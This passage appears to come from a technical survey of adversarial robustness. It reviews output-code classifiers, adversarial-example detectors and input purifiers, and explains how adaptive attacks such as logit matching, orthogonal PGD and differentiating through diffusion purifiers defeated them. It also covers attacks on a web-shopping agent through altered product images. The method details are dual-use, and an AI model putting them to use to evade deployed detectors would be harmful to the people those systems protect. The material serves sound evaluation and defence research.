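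With two PGD steps during training, the per-bit method reached 41.6% robust accuracy and the whole-ensemble method 34.2%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost the same (80.7% and 80.5%). Five steps raised the per-bit method's robust accuracy to 44.2% but lowered its clean accuracy to 75.2%. More steps hardly helped the whole-ensemble method, which reached 36.4% robust accuracy with five and 34.8% with ten.

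For these models, Philippon and Gagné reported only two of the ten attacks, both with the last success kept. They also did not train an ordinary network on attacked images for comparison. In Verma and Swami's tests, the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47.0% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Per-bit training is the better way to train a code, but these results are no evidence that a coded network beats an ordinary one when both receive adversarial training.

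### Stronger claims from weaker tests

Song and colleagues reported much higher accuracy. Their 30-bit code came from a search that spread out both the codewords and the columns. They trained all the classifiers together, with an extra loss term that discourages overconfident outputs. The classifiers share eight of the nine main blocks of a ResNet-20. At ε = 0.04, the model kept 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.1% for Verma and Swami's 16-bit defence.

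They followed part of Tramèr and colleagues' advice by leaving out the logarithm and attacking with a hinge loss, but they kept the tanh. Their own results suggest that the attack was weak. Verma and Swami had measured 51.5% accuracy for the 16-bit defence using plain PGD at the smaller budget of 0.031. In a separate test at ε = 0.03, Song and colleagues' own model kept only 59.6%. Accuracy can't rise with the budget, so 71.6% can't be the true figure at 0.04. An undefended ResNet-20 still had 10.9% accuracy in that test, although 200 steps of PGD normally leave such a network with almost none.

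Song and colleagues found that sharing layers helps, the opposite of what Philippon and Gagné concluded. Their accuracy fell from 71.6% to 51.1% when they removed the sharing. They attributed this to overfitting, since the version without sharing has 8.2 million parameters instead of half a million. The two designs differ in other ways too, but the simplest explanation is that a weak attack fools the shared network less often. Philippon and Gagné's results are better evidence, because they attacked all their versions in more ways and kept successful perturbations.

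In *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, Gupta and Amin (2021) looked for the best possible codebook. Ten classes allow 511 useful columns, each a different way of splitting the classes into two groups. Their program chooses 20 of these to maximise the smallest distance between codewords, while rejecting pairs of columns that are too similar. The best code has a minimum distance of 10. They then trained a separate ResNet-18 for each column on clean images only.

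| Codebook | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, 20 networks | 24.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| Random dense code | 24.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| One network per class | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| One network per pair of classes (45) | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ten-class network | 15.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The two codebooks without a large minimum distance also use independent networks, yet they lost all their accuracy. If the measurements are right, independence isn't enough, and the distance between codewords matters as well. But the first 2/255 of budget took about 51 points off the optimised code's clean accuracy of 75.5%, and the next 6/255 took less than eight. Flattening this early suggests that the attack got stuck on the remaining images. Gupta and Amin used PGD with 30 steps and five random starts, and attacked the same smooth class scores the model predicts with.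 They avoided the best-known mistake, but they didn't test larger budgets on CIFAR-10, where a faulty attack would have been easier to spot. They wrote that their approach still needed testing against other attacks.

The most recent of these defences had the least informative test. Chou and Chen first train the network without labels, then derive each class's codeword by averaging the network's outputs over images of that class. They tested three versions with a single-step attack and with PGD, but they did not use an adaptive attack or report the attack budget or number of steps. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, their most robust version kept 14.5% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 0%. Another version kept 40.8% under the single-step attack but only 3.2% under PGD, so a modestly stronger attack removed most of its apparent robustness.

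### An attacker without the weights

A defence that fails in a white-box test might still be useful against an attacker who can't see its weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests this for nine defences, including the 32-bit version of Verma and Swami's code. The attacker uses the defence to label training images, trains a substitute network on those labels, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the defence. This adapts the attack to the defence's labels, though not to the structure of the code. Masked gradients don't help against it, because the gradients come from the substitute.

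On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had the full training set, the strongest attack left the undefended network with 25.9% accuracy and the coded one with 22.9%. When the attacker had only a quarter of the training images, the undefended network kept 59.7% accuracy and the coded one 41.4%. The code did help against single-step attacks and against an attacker with only 1% of the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average. The undefended CIFAR-10 network was a deeper ResNet-56, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code. Still, a defence meant to prevent one perturbation from fooling many networks should have done better against transferred images. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test a code with fully independent networks.

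### The gap to adversarial training

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists its leading CIFAR-10 network at 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that network first in June 2026. The attack budget is ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, almost the same as in Philippon and Gagné's tests. Their independent 16-bit code scores about 47 points lower on robust accuracy and 8 points lower on clean images.

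The higher number also comes from a stronger attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, whose four attacks *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as a version of PGD with cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size, a second version aimed at particular wrong classes, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack that uses no gradients. Philippon and Gagné ran ten attacks but scored each one separately, and their lowest figure comes from a single attack. Counting an image as broken if any of the ten succeeded would probably give a lower score.

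| Model | Clean images | Lowest reported robust accuracy | Budget (ℓ∞) | Test behind that figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippon and Gagné, 16 independent bits | 85.8% | 26.4% | 0.031 | Best single result of eight ℓ∞ attacks |
| Philippon and Gagné, with per-bit adversarial training | 75.2% | 44.2% | 0.031 | Two PGD attacks |
| Song and colleagues, 30 shared bits | 85.1% | 59.6% | 0.03 | PGD, 200 steps, with signs of weakness |
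| Gupta and Amin, 20 optimised bits | 75.5% | 16.5% | 0.031 | PGD, 30 steps, five starts |
| RobustBench leader | 93.7% | 73.7% | 0.031 | AutoAttack |

The leading network is far larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, so it is not directly comparable. A fair test would train the same network on the same data with one-hot labels and with a code, and attack both equally hard. Still, the comparison makes the highest result claimed for a code look doubtful. Song and colleagues reported 69.4% at ε = 0.03 for an adversarially trained model based on ResNet-20, only about four points below the best network of 2026.

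AutoAttack alone wouldn't show how much robustness output codes add. RobustBench's second-placed network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% after testers added BPDA to the attack. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks for this reason. Against an output code, AutoAttack would optimise class scores that add up all the bits, and optimising such sums had stalled on Zhang and colleagues' traffic signs.

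### Real robustness or an unfinished attack

The 26.4% that remained under Philippon and Gagné's attacks could be real robustness from errors that no longer occur together, or better attacks might eliminate it.

The results suggest that output codes do add robustness. Accuracy under attack rises steadily as bits share fewer layers, under both losses and both measures of perturbation size. An ordinary ensemble of 16 independent networks gains almost nothing, so the number of networks can't explain the improvement. Leaving out the tanh made the PGD attacks on the independent 16-bit code slightly weaker, which suggests that the decoder isn't the main obstacle to the attack. Accuracy also falls to about 0% at ε = 0.08, which makes severe gradient masking unlikely but doesn't prove that the attack finds most of the adversarial perturbations available at ε = 0.031.

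One simple change to the attack removed more than a third of the measured robustness, and Philippon and Gagné left out several well-known improvements. They didn't run a multi-targeted attack, which had helped to defeat the original defence. They also didn't use the worst-bit loss or smaller steps, and they report no repeated random starts. These changes should matter most against independent networks, because the attack has to find one perturbation that works against several networks with unrelated gradients.

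Both explanations are probably partly right. Zhang and colleagues had to change images 1.2 to 1.5 times as much to fool their coded networks, even though the bits shared layers. Using a separate network for each bit may well increase that factor. Accuracy falls steeply in this range of budgets, so a moderate increase in the change needed can make a large difference to accuracy at a fixed budget. On this view, the code still protects some images at a budget of 0.031, but offers little protection at two or three times that budget.

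A stronger attack on the independent code would show how much of the 26.4% remains, but only a certificate could prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Gupta and Amin suggested certified defences as further work. Neither they nor Philippon and Gagné computed any certificates, so no robust accuracy above zero is proven for these coded classifiers.

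## Getting past the detector

The coded classifiers of Verma and Swami always return a class, even when the predicted bits are far from every codeword. A system that can also reject inputs has an easier task, because it only has to detect that something is wrong. This makes attacks harder, since the altered image has to fool the classifier and also pass the detector.

Attacks that ignore the detector usually leave signs of tampering. PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier has changed its answer, so the network often ends up far more confident than it is on ordinary images. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change stop just past the decision boundary, where few ordinary images lie. A detector can easily learn to spot either sign, but both result from what these attacks aim for, and an attacker can choose a different aim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*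 (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, bypassed ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

### Noise as a probe

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial perturbations are fragile. Random noise changes the logits of an ordinary image only slightly. When noise is added to an attacked image, it partly undoes the perturbation, and the logits shift back towards the right class. The right class usually still doesn't have the highest logit, so classifying noisy copies would not correct the error, but the direction of the shift shows which class the image came from.

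If ŷ is the class that the network predicts and z_i is the logit of another class i, the detector computes

S_i(x) = E_δ[ (z_i(x + δ) − z_ŷ(x + δ)) − (z_i(x) − z_ŷ(x)) ],

the average amount by which class i gains on the predicted class under random noise δ. It rescales this score using clean training images and compares it with a threshold for that pair of classes. If any class exceeds its threshold, the detector flags the image.

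The corrector uses the same scores. The simple version returns the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. A better version uses a logistic regression for each predicted class, trained on the scores of attacked images.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended wide ResNet to 2.6%. The detector caught 99.1% of the attacked images and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. The corrector raised accuracy under attack to 92.7%, while an adversarially trained wide ResNet reached 55.2%.

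Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that took the defence into account. They averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation would survive the noise. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives, and corrected accuracy fell to 56.0%. They still considered these figures remarkably high.

### Two terms, two ways to be caught

Tramèr and colleagues found out why this attack had failed by splitting the score into two parts:

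S_i(x) = E_δ[ z_i(x + δ) − z_ŷ(x + δ) ] + [ z_ŷ(x) − z_i(x) ].

The first part measures sensitivity to noise and is large if noise often makes the network switch to class i. The second measures confidence and is large if the network strongly prefers its prediction on the image without noise. An attack has to keep the sum small. The invented numbers below show how the standard attacks fail against a threshold of 3.

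| Image | Noise term | Confidence term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −7 | 8 | 1 |
| PGD | −25 | 40 | 15 |
| Smallest successful change | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| PGD averaged over noise | −33 | 40 | 7 |

PGD fails because of the detector's confidence term. The smallest change that crosses the decision boundary produces a wrong answer with almost no confidence, so it avoids that term, but noise easily pushes the image back over the boundary. Averaging over noise makes the wrong answer more stable, which lowers the detector's first term, but the attack still maximises a loss that rewards excessive confidence.

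A successful attack therefore has to produce an image that is about as confident and as stable as an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

which is feature matching applied to the logits. They tested two of the defence's settings at ε = 8/255. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. More noise sources give the detector more chances to flag a clean image, so it needs looser thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate.

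They then averaged the matching loss over noisy copies of the attacked image, and detection fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had also used noise averaging, but on a loss that increased confidence.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of clean images in the target class, both with and without noise, instead of copying one image. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test caught at most 2.2% of the attacked images. They then trained a small neural network to recognise the new attack from its logits, and it caught 62.7%. Once they included this network in the attack's objective, it caught only 1.7%. After many rounds of attacking and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%.

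These attacks targeted classifiers that had not been adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise test would work on an adversarially trained network, whose logits are harder to match.

### Satisfying the classifier and the detector together

Logit matching works when the detector reads the logits or something computed from them. For other detectors, attackers traditionally minimise a weighted sum L(x′) + λ · D(x′), where L is the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class and D is the detector's suspicion score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this often fails in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. If λ is too large, the attack keeps lowering a suspicion score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the right answer, which they call perturbation waste. The attacker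 doesn't know the best λ in advance, and it may change during the attack, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, takes a step to lower L if the classifier doesn't yet predict the target class, and a step to lower D otherwise.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, though, so a step against one undoes progress on the other. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part. When it works on the classifier, it replaces the gradient ∇L with

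∇L − ( (∇L · ∇D) / ‖∇D‖² ) · ∇D,

which is perpendicular to ∇D. When it works on the detector, L and D swap places. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, that L falls fastest in the direction (3, 1), and that D falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A small step along (3, 1) raises the suspicion score. Subtracting the conflicting part gives (2, 2), which still lowers L but leaves D unchanged to a first approximation.

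Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the network during training that attract gradient attacks, and then looks for the activations these patterns cause.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to read the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image.
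- The SPAM detector looks at the statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels.

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier returned a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the image. The table shows the better of the two new attacks for the first three detectors. For SPAM, it shows orthogonal PGD, the only one tried because SPAM was slow to run. The false-positive rate is in brackets.

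| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | New attack, ε = 0.01 (5%) | New attack, ε = 0.031 (5%) | New attack, ε = 0.031 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | up to 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | up to 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

Even a defender who rejected half of all clean images would have stopped only a minority of the attacks at the larger budget. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced SPAM's original final classifier with a small neural network, so this result is more a test of whether pixel statistics can reveal attacks than of the exact published detector.

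Neither attack was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal PGD 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, and a tester should at least run both attacks.

### What a robust detector would imply

Detection looks easier than correction. A code with minimum distance d detects up to d − 1 errors but corrects only ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, about half as many. Tramèr (2021) proved a similar relation for adversarial examples in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

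Here, a detector is robust on an image x if the system accepts x and classifies it correctly, and rejects or correctly classifies every other input within ε of x. The new classifier receives an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the system's answer for x̂. If not, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the system's answer for that input.

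The search always succeeds because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds another input x′ instead, x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so an accepted x′ must have the right label.

This is close to nearest-codeword decoding, with clean images as the codewords. For example, the five-bit repetition code detects up to four errors. A decoder that receives 10110 can search all strings within two flips and will find only one codeword, 11111.

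For images, the search is usually far too slow to run, because the detector is a neural network and the search must cover a vast number of inputs. The theorem is still a useful check on published claims. Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by using more computation at classification time, and that a lack of training data seems to be the main obstacle. A detection result that implies a classifier far better than any existing one should therefore be about as surprising as a direct claim to have built that classifier. Either the developers have made an unrecognised breakthrough in robust classification, or the attack they used to test the detector was too weak.

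Most detection papers don't report robust accuracy in this form, but a reader can calculate a lower bound on the claim:

claimed robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images).

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of adaptive attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 4 and misclassified 5% of clean images. Its claimed robust accuracy is therefore at least 56%, which implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at that budget. The same method was claimed to work on handwritten digits at a budget larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At such a budget, an attacker can often submit that other image.

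Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. The claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best at the time. Most of the detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack, and the check would have cast doubt on the claims before anyone wrote one.

*The Odds are Odd* was one of the two that passed the check. Its results implied 66% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, below the best classifier's 79%. Even so, the right attack evaded its detector completely. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector works, although a claim that fails it deserves suspicion.

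The reverse theorem also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a slow detector can reject any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, and this detector is robust at ε. Consistent with this, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs thus roughly doubles the perturbation size a defence can withstand, if researchers can make the detector fast enough to use.

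### Rejecting unless every bit agrees

An output code can serve as a detector without any extra network. The strictest rule accepts an image only if all the predicted bits match a codeword. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (Fentham, Parker and Ryan, 2023) describes a classifier with an adjustable rule. It uses one network per bit, accepts exact matches, corrects strings within t bits of a codeword, and rejects everything else.

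The choice of t involves a trade-off. Fentham and colleagues calculate the chance that a random string of n bits gets a class label as

M · Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from 0 to t,

where M is the number of classes. The table applies this formula to a 16-bit code with ten classes and d = 8. It also shows how many clean images the rule would reject if each bit were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others.

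| Bits corrected (t) | Clean images rejected | Random strings accepted | Flips needed to reach the nearest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.3% | 7 |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 11% | 5 |

With no correction, the attacker must flip all eight differing bits and leave the other eight unchanged, but the system rejects more than half of its legitimate inputs. A real network would reject fewer, since its mistakes tend to cluster on the same difficult images. Each bit of correction reduces the number of bits the attacker must flip by one.

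The strict rule adds less security than the last column suggests. If the changes needed for different bits are orthogonal in pixel space, flipping eight bits takes a perturbation only about 26% larger than flipping five. Bit errors are also not independent under attack. Gupta and Amin found that the correlation between bit errors in their 20-network code was almost ten times higher on attacked images than on natural ones. Zhang and colleagues could make all 16 bits match a wrong codeword by requiring a confidence margin, although their networks shared layers.

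Philippon and Gagné's count of wrong bits suggests that the strict rule might help more when every bit has its own network. Their attacks on such codes tended to stop at the smallest number of flips that changed the answer, so the strict rule would have rejected those images. But the attacks were not required to flip more bits. A fair test would require them to produce a complete wrong codeword, for example with the worst-bit loss, and would compare the strict rule with the correcting rule at the same false-positive rate.

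### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Papers on recent detectors usually include an attack on the detector itself, but the quality of these attacks varies. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss and maximises the difference, which is the old weighted sum with the weight fixed at one. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text together, includes selective gradient descent among its adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses attacks in its final tests that target the classifier and the detector together.

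Non-adaptive and adaptive attacks can still give very different results. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconstruct the activations of a network's middle layers from its last layer, and also checks how much the output moves when the image changes slightly. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.99% of the time. At ε = 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, orthogonal PGD reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%, and a weighted-sum attack on the full detector reduced it to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight.

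The older style of attack did better here, even though the gradients conflicted in the way orthogonal PGD is meant to handle. Yun and colleagues found that the gradient for fooling the classifier and the one for lowering the reconstruction score pointed against each other on 99.8% of images. They also ran a gradient-free attack, which left accuracy at 97.6%, but it used only the classifier's outputs and was not designed to avoid the detector. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the detector masks gradients.

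The same detector did far better on an adversarially trained network, with more than 93% robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate. This figure leaves out images that the network misclassified before the attack, and it doesn't count rejected clean images as errors. If the network classified 85% of clean images correctly, the figure would fall to between 74% and 79% under Tramèr's definition. That would imply a classifier roughly as robust at 4/255 as the best one of 2021, built on a network with fewer than two million parameters. The result may be right, but it needs a stronger test than a weighted sum with three different weights.

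Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked each of four common detection scores directly, including the classifier's top probability and the distance of its activations from typical ones. On three image sets at ε = 8/255, between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial images got past the detector. Their own detector is a copy of the classifier, trained on images that fool the classifier and challenge the copy. It rejects an input if the copy gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. Between 51% and 57% of the adversarial images got past it, compared with 99.8% without the training on attacked images.

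Three attacks gave almost identical results, which suggests that the optimisation had converged. But they all used the same budget and aimed at one preset wrong class per image. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes would probably do better. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3, about 95% of the adversarial images got past the detector on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness against a different type of perturbation. Part of the difference may come from the larger budget, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an ℓ2 change of only about 1.7.

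Tramèr's formula converts the CIFAR-10 result to about 30% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The claim is believable because it doesn't imply more robustness than known classifiers already have. The converted figure is also far below the 73.7% of RobustBench's leading network, which is much larger and doesn't reject any inputs.

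## Attacking the step that repairs the input

A detector that rejects an image leaves the system without a classification. A self-driving car can't ignore a stop sign just because someone has tampered with it, and braking at every suspicious sign would be dangerous too. Some defences therefore try to undo the tampering and classify the result. Given an altered image x′, the system outputs f(C(x′)), where C is the corrector and f is the classifier. The attacker needs an x′ for which this output is wrong.

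### Repairing an attack that was aimed elsewhere

Many developers have tested such systems by attacking the classifier alone, running the resulting images through the corrector, and counting how many the classifier then gets right. This shows only that the corrector undoes one set of perturbations. An attack on the classifier alone searches for images that fool it without repair, and these need not include the images that fool it after repair. The classifier gets some images right as they arrive but wrong once the corrector has changed them, and a tester who attacks the classifier alone would discard these as failed attacks.

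Suppose a signal has five values, all 0, and the classifier makes a mistake if any value is above 0.5. The corrector replaces each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours. An attacker who ignores the corrector sends 0 0 1 0 0, which the corrector turns back into five zeros. An attacker who knows about it sends 0 1 1 0 0, which passes through unchanged. A test using only the first attack would show perfect repair, although the corrector only forces the attacker to change two values instead of one.

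JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, gives similar results when applied to the inputs of modern models. In a test on a vision-language model, compression cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but attacking through the compression step raised it to 53.3% (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*).

### Rebuilding an image from its largest frequencies

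Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, designed a corrector with a mathematical guarantee. Their attacker has an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many pixels can change but not how much each one changes, as with stickers on road signs. The defence relies on a property also used in JPEG compression: a few frequency components describe most of a natural image.

The corrector receives y = x + e, where x is the original image and e is the tampering. It assumes that x has only k large frequency components and that e affects at most t pixels, and it estimates both by repeating two steps:

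1. Subtract the current estimate of e from y, compute the frequency components, and keep the k largest.
2. Turn these components back into an image, subtract it from y, and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of e.

The classifier then takes the rebuilt image as input. Bafna and colleagues trained it on images reduced to their k largest components, which lowered its accuracy on handwritten digits by less than one percentage point.

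They proved that if an attacker changes t pixels of an n-pixel image, the recovered components differ from the image's true k largest components by at most a constant times √(kt/n) · ‖r‖, where r is the part of the image outside those k components. The bound holds for any set of t pixels and any changes to them, as long as t is at most a constant times n/k. The result resembles the theorem about minimum distance, with sparse images in place of codewords.

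However, the proof requires 3√(kt/n) to be at most about 0.19. The digit images have n = 784 pixels, and Bafna and colleagues used k = 40 components, so a single changed pixel (t = 1) already gives 0.68. To cover 55 changed pixels, the proof would need an image of roughly 550,000 pixels that 40 components still describe well. The theorem also guarantees only that the rebuilt image is close to the original, and a classifier can still misclassify a close image.

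The experiments therefore had to carry the claim. Bafna and colleagues used an attack that repeatedly picks the most influential pixels, and ran it on the classifier without the corrector:

| Pixels changed | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 15 | 70.6% | 93.5% |
| 25 | 48.7% | 88.5% |
| 55 | 31.1% | 77.7% |

They did consider an attacker who works backwards from the corrector, but thought it unclear how anyone could do so because the defence was "non-differentiable". As a precaution, they suggested starting the algorithm from random values, but left this out of their experiments because existing attacks did not target their defence.

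Tramèr and colleagues found that the corrector was differentiable. The frequency transform is linear, and the step that keeps only the largest values passes gradients through them. The researchers only had to rewrite the code in a library that computes gradients automatically. Their standard attack on f(C(x)) then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, versus 15 for an undefended model. Accuracy with 15 changed pixels is therefore at most about 50%, compared with the 93.5% in the table.

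The attack was also a quick version that doesn't try each wrong class in turn, so a fuller search would succeed by changing even fewer pixels. Tramèr and colleagues had doubted the original claim before running any experiments, because earlier research had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

### Adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one as a corrector in a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the received image with noise,

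x_t = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Too much noise erases the content of the picture, and too little leaves the attacker's perturbation in place. With a common noise schedule, 100 steps of noise have a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. That is about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

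To get the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. Ordinary software stores the intermediate values of each network run until it has computed the gradient, so 100 steps need roughly 100 times the memory of one. The noise is random, so the attacker must also average over many draws with EOT. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws at each. If every purification takes 100 denoising steps, this attack runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for one image.

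Testers had used two shortcuts. One was BPDA, which here leaves the purifier out of the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works on blurring and JPEG but much less well on diffusion purifiers, because they change even clean images considerably. The other was the adjoint method, which DiffPure's developers used. It recovers the gradient without storing the denoising steps, by solving a second equation backwards through the process, but errors in the numerical solver can spoil the result.

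Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate, a shorter denoising chain that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. Its gradients are only approximate, but the attacker can compute them directly. They tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped (BPDA) | Gradient attack | 81.5% |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4% |
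| Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.8% |

The accuracy of GDMP, a diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under the surrogate attack. Lee and Kim also checked the adjoint method on SODEF, a defence small enough for exact gradients. Accuracy was 57.8% with the adjoint method and 49.3% with exact gradients. The classifier without SODEF had 53.7%, so the adjoint method's faulty gradients had made a harmful defence look useful.

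A later paper, *ADBM* (2024), tested DiffPure using gradient checkpointing, which stores only the images between the denoising steps and recomputes the rest when needed. This gives exact gradients but takes more computation. *ADBM* reports 45.8% accuracy under attack for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, close to Lee and Kim's result. With a different sampler, accuracy was 41.4% with one denoising step and 41.2% with 100. For that sampler, the extra steps made attacks require more computation but added no robustness.

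The remaining accuracy seems to come mostly from the randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examines an attacker who knows the random draws, and concludes that these purifiers evade effective attack directions by chance and can't remove the perturbation. If that is right, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has an advantage that testing each image once won't reveal. If the system misclassifies an altered image on 15% of its random draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

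Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, criticised earlier evaluations for purifying the final image only once. They also found errors in the existing checkpointing code:

- A software library rounded the time values, so the diffusion model received slightly different inputs when the attack recomputed a step.
- Most attacks averaged over too few noise draws, because standard tools purified the copies one at a time.
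- Some purifiers use the received image to guide the denoising, and the code ignored gradients through this guidance. A few start from pure noise, so guidance is the attacker's only way to influence the output.

Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and counted an image as broken if any of several purifications led to a mistake. They measured robust accuracy below 17.19%. Part of the drop from 46% comes from the stricter count, which also penalises a randomised system for occasional mistakes on unaltered images. They report that their attack was also stronger than earlier ones under the old single-purification test.

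Taking a majority vote over several purified copies removes much of this luck, and Kassis and colleagues found that it restored some robustness against perturbations with an ordinary budget. They then adapted a watermark-removal method that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise doesn't easily drown out. Accuracy fell to about 0% even with the vote. This attack limits a perceptual measure of how much the image changes, not the change to each pixel, so the result doesn't replace the figures at ε = 8/255. But it shows that the purifier fails against changes people would hardly notice.

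Diffusion models can also serve as the denoiser in randomised smoothing, whose certificates are unaffected by these attacks but cover only small ℓ2 changes.

Newer purifiers also take a lot of computation to attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on a purifier with just nine denoising steps, but the attack took two A100 graphics cards two days for 64 images. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a purifier whose adaptive test still uses BPDA with EOT, because full gradients take too much computation. Lee and Kim's results suggest that such a test could overstate robustness by tens of percentage points. *TARO* (2026) presents a purifier that keeps some accuracy under the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues, which reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%.

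Lin and colleagues put diffusion purifiers in front of an agent that shops on web pages. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64 of 255 brightness steps, which is clearly visible, and optimised the change to survive compression and resizing. With a fast diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages. Simple transformations that did no more harm on clean pages than the purifier reached at most 40.0%. The attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so 85.0% is a non-adaptive result. Lin and colleagues report it separately from accuracy under attacks optimised through the purifier, which they treat as an upper bound.

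### A gate that decides whether to repair

Repairing every image harms the clean ones, so some defences repair only images that look suspicious. Two such defences from 2025 protect CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP classifies an image by finding the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's.

Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) adds random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves. If the embedding moves unusually little, TTC treats the image as attacked and runs its own version of PGD, which pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it was. This objective does not steer the embedding towards the right class.

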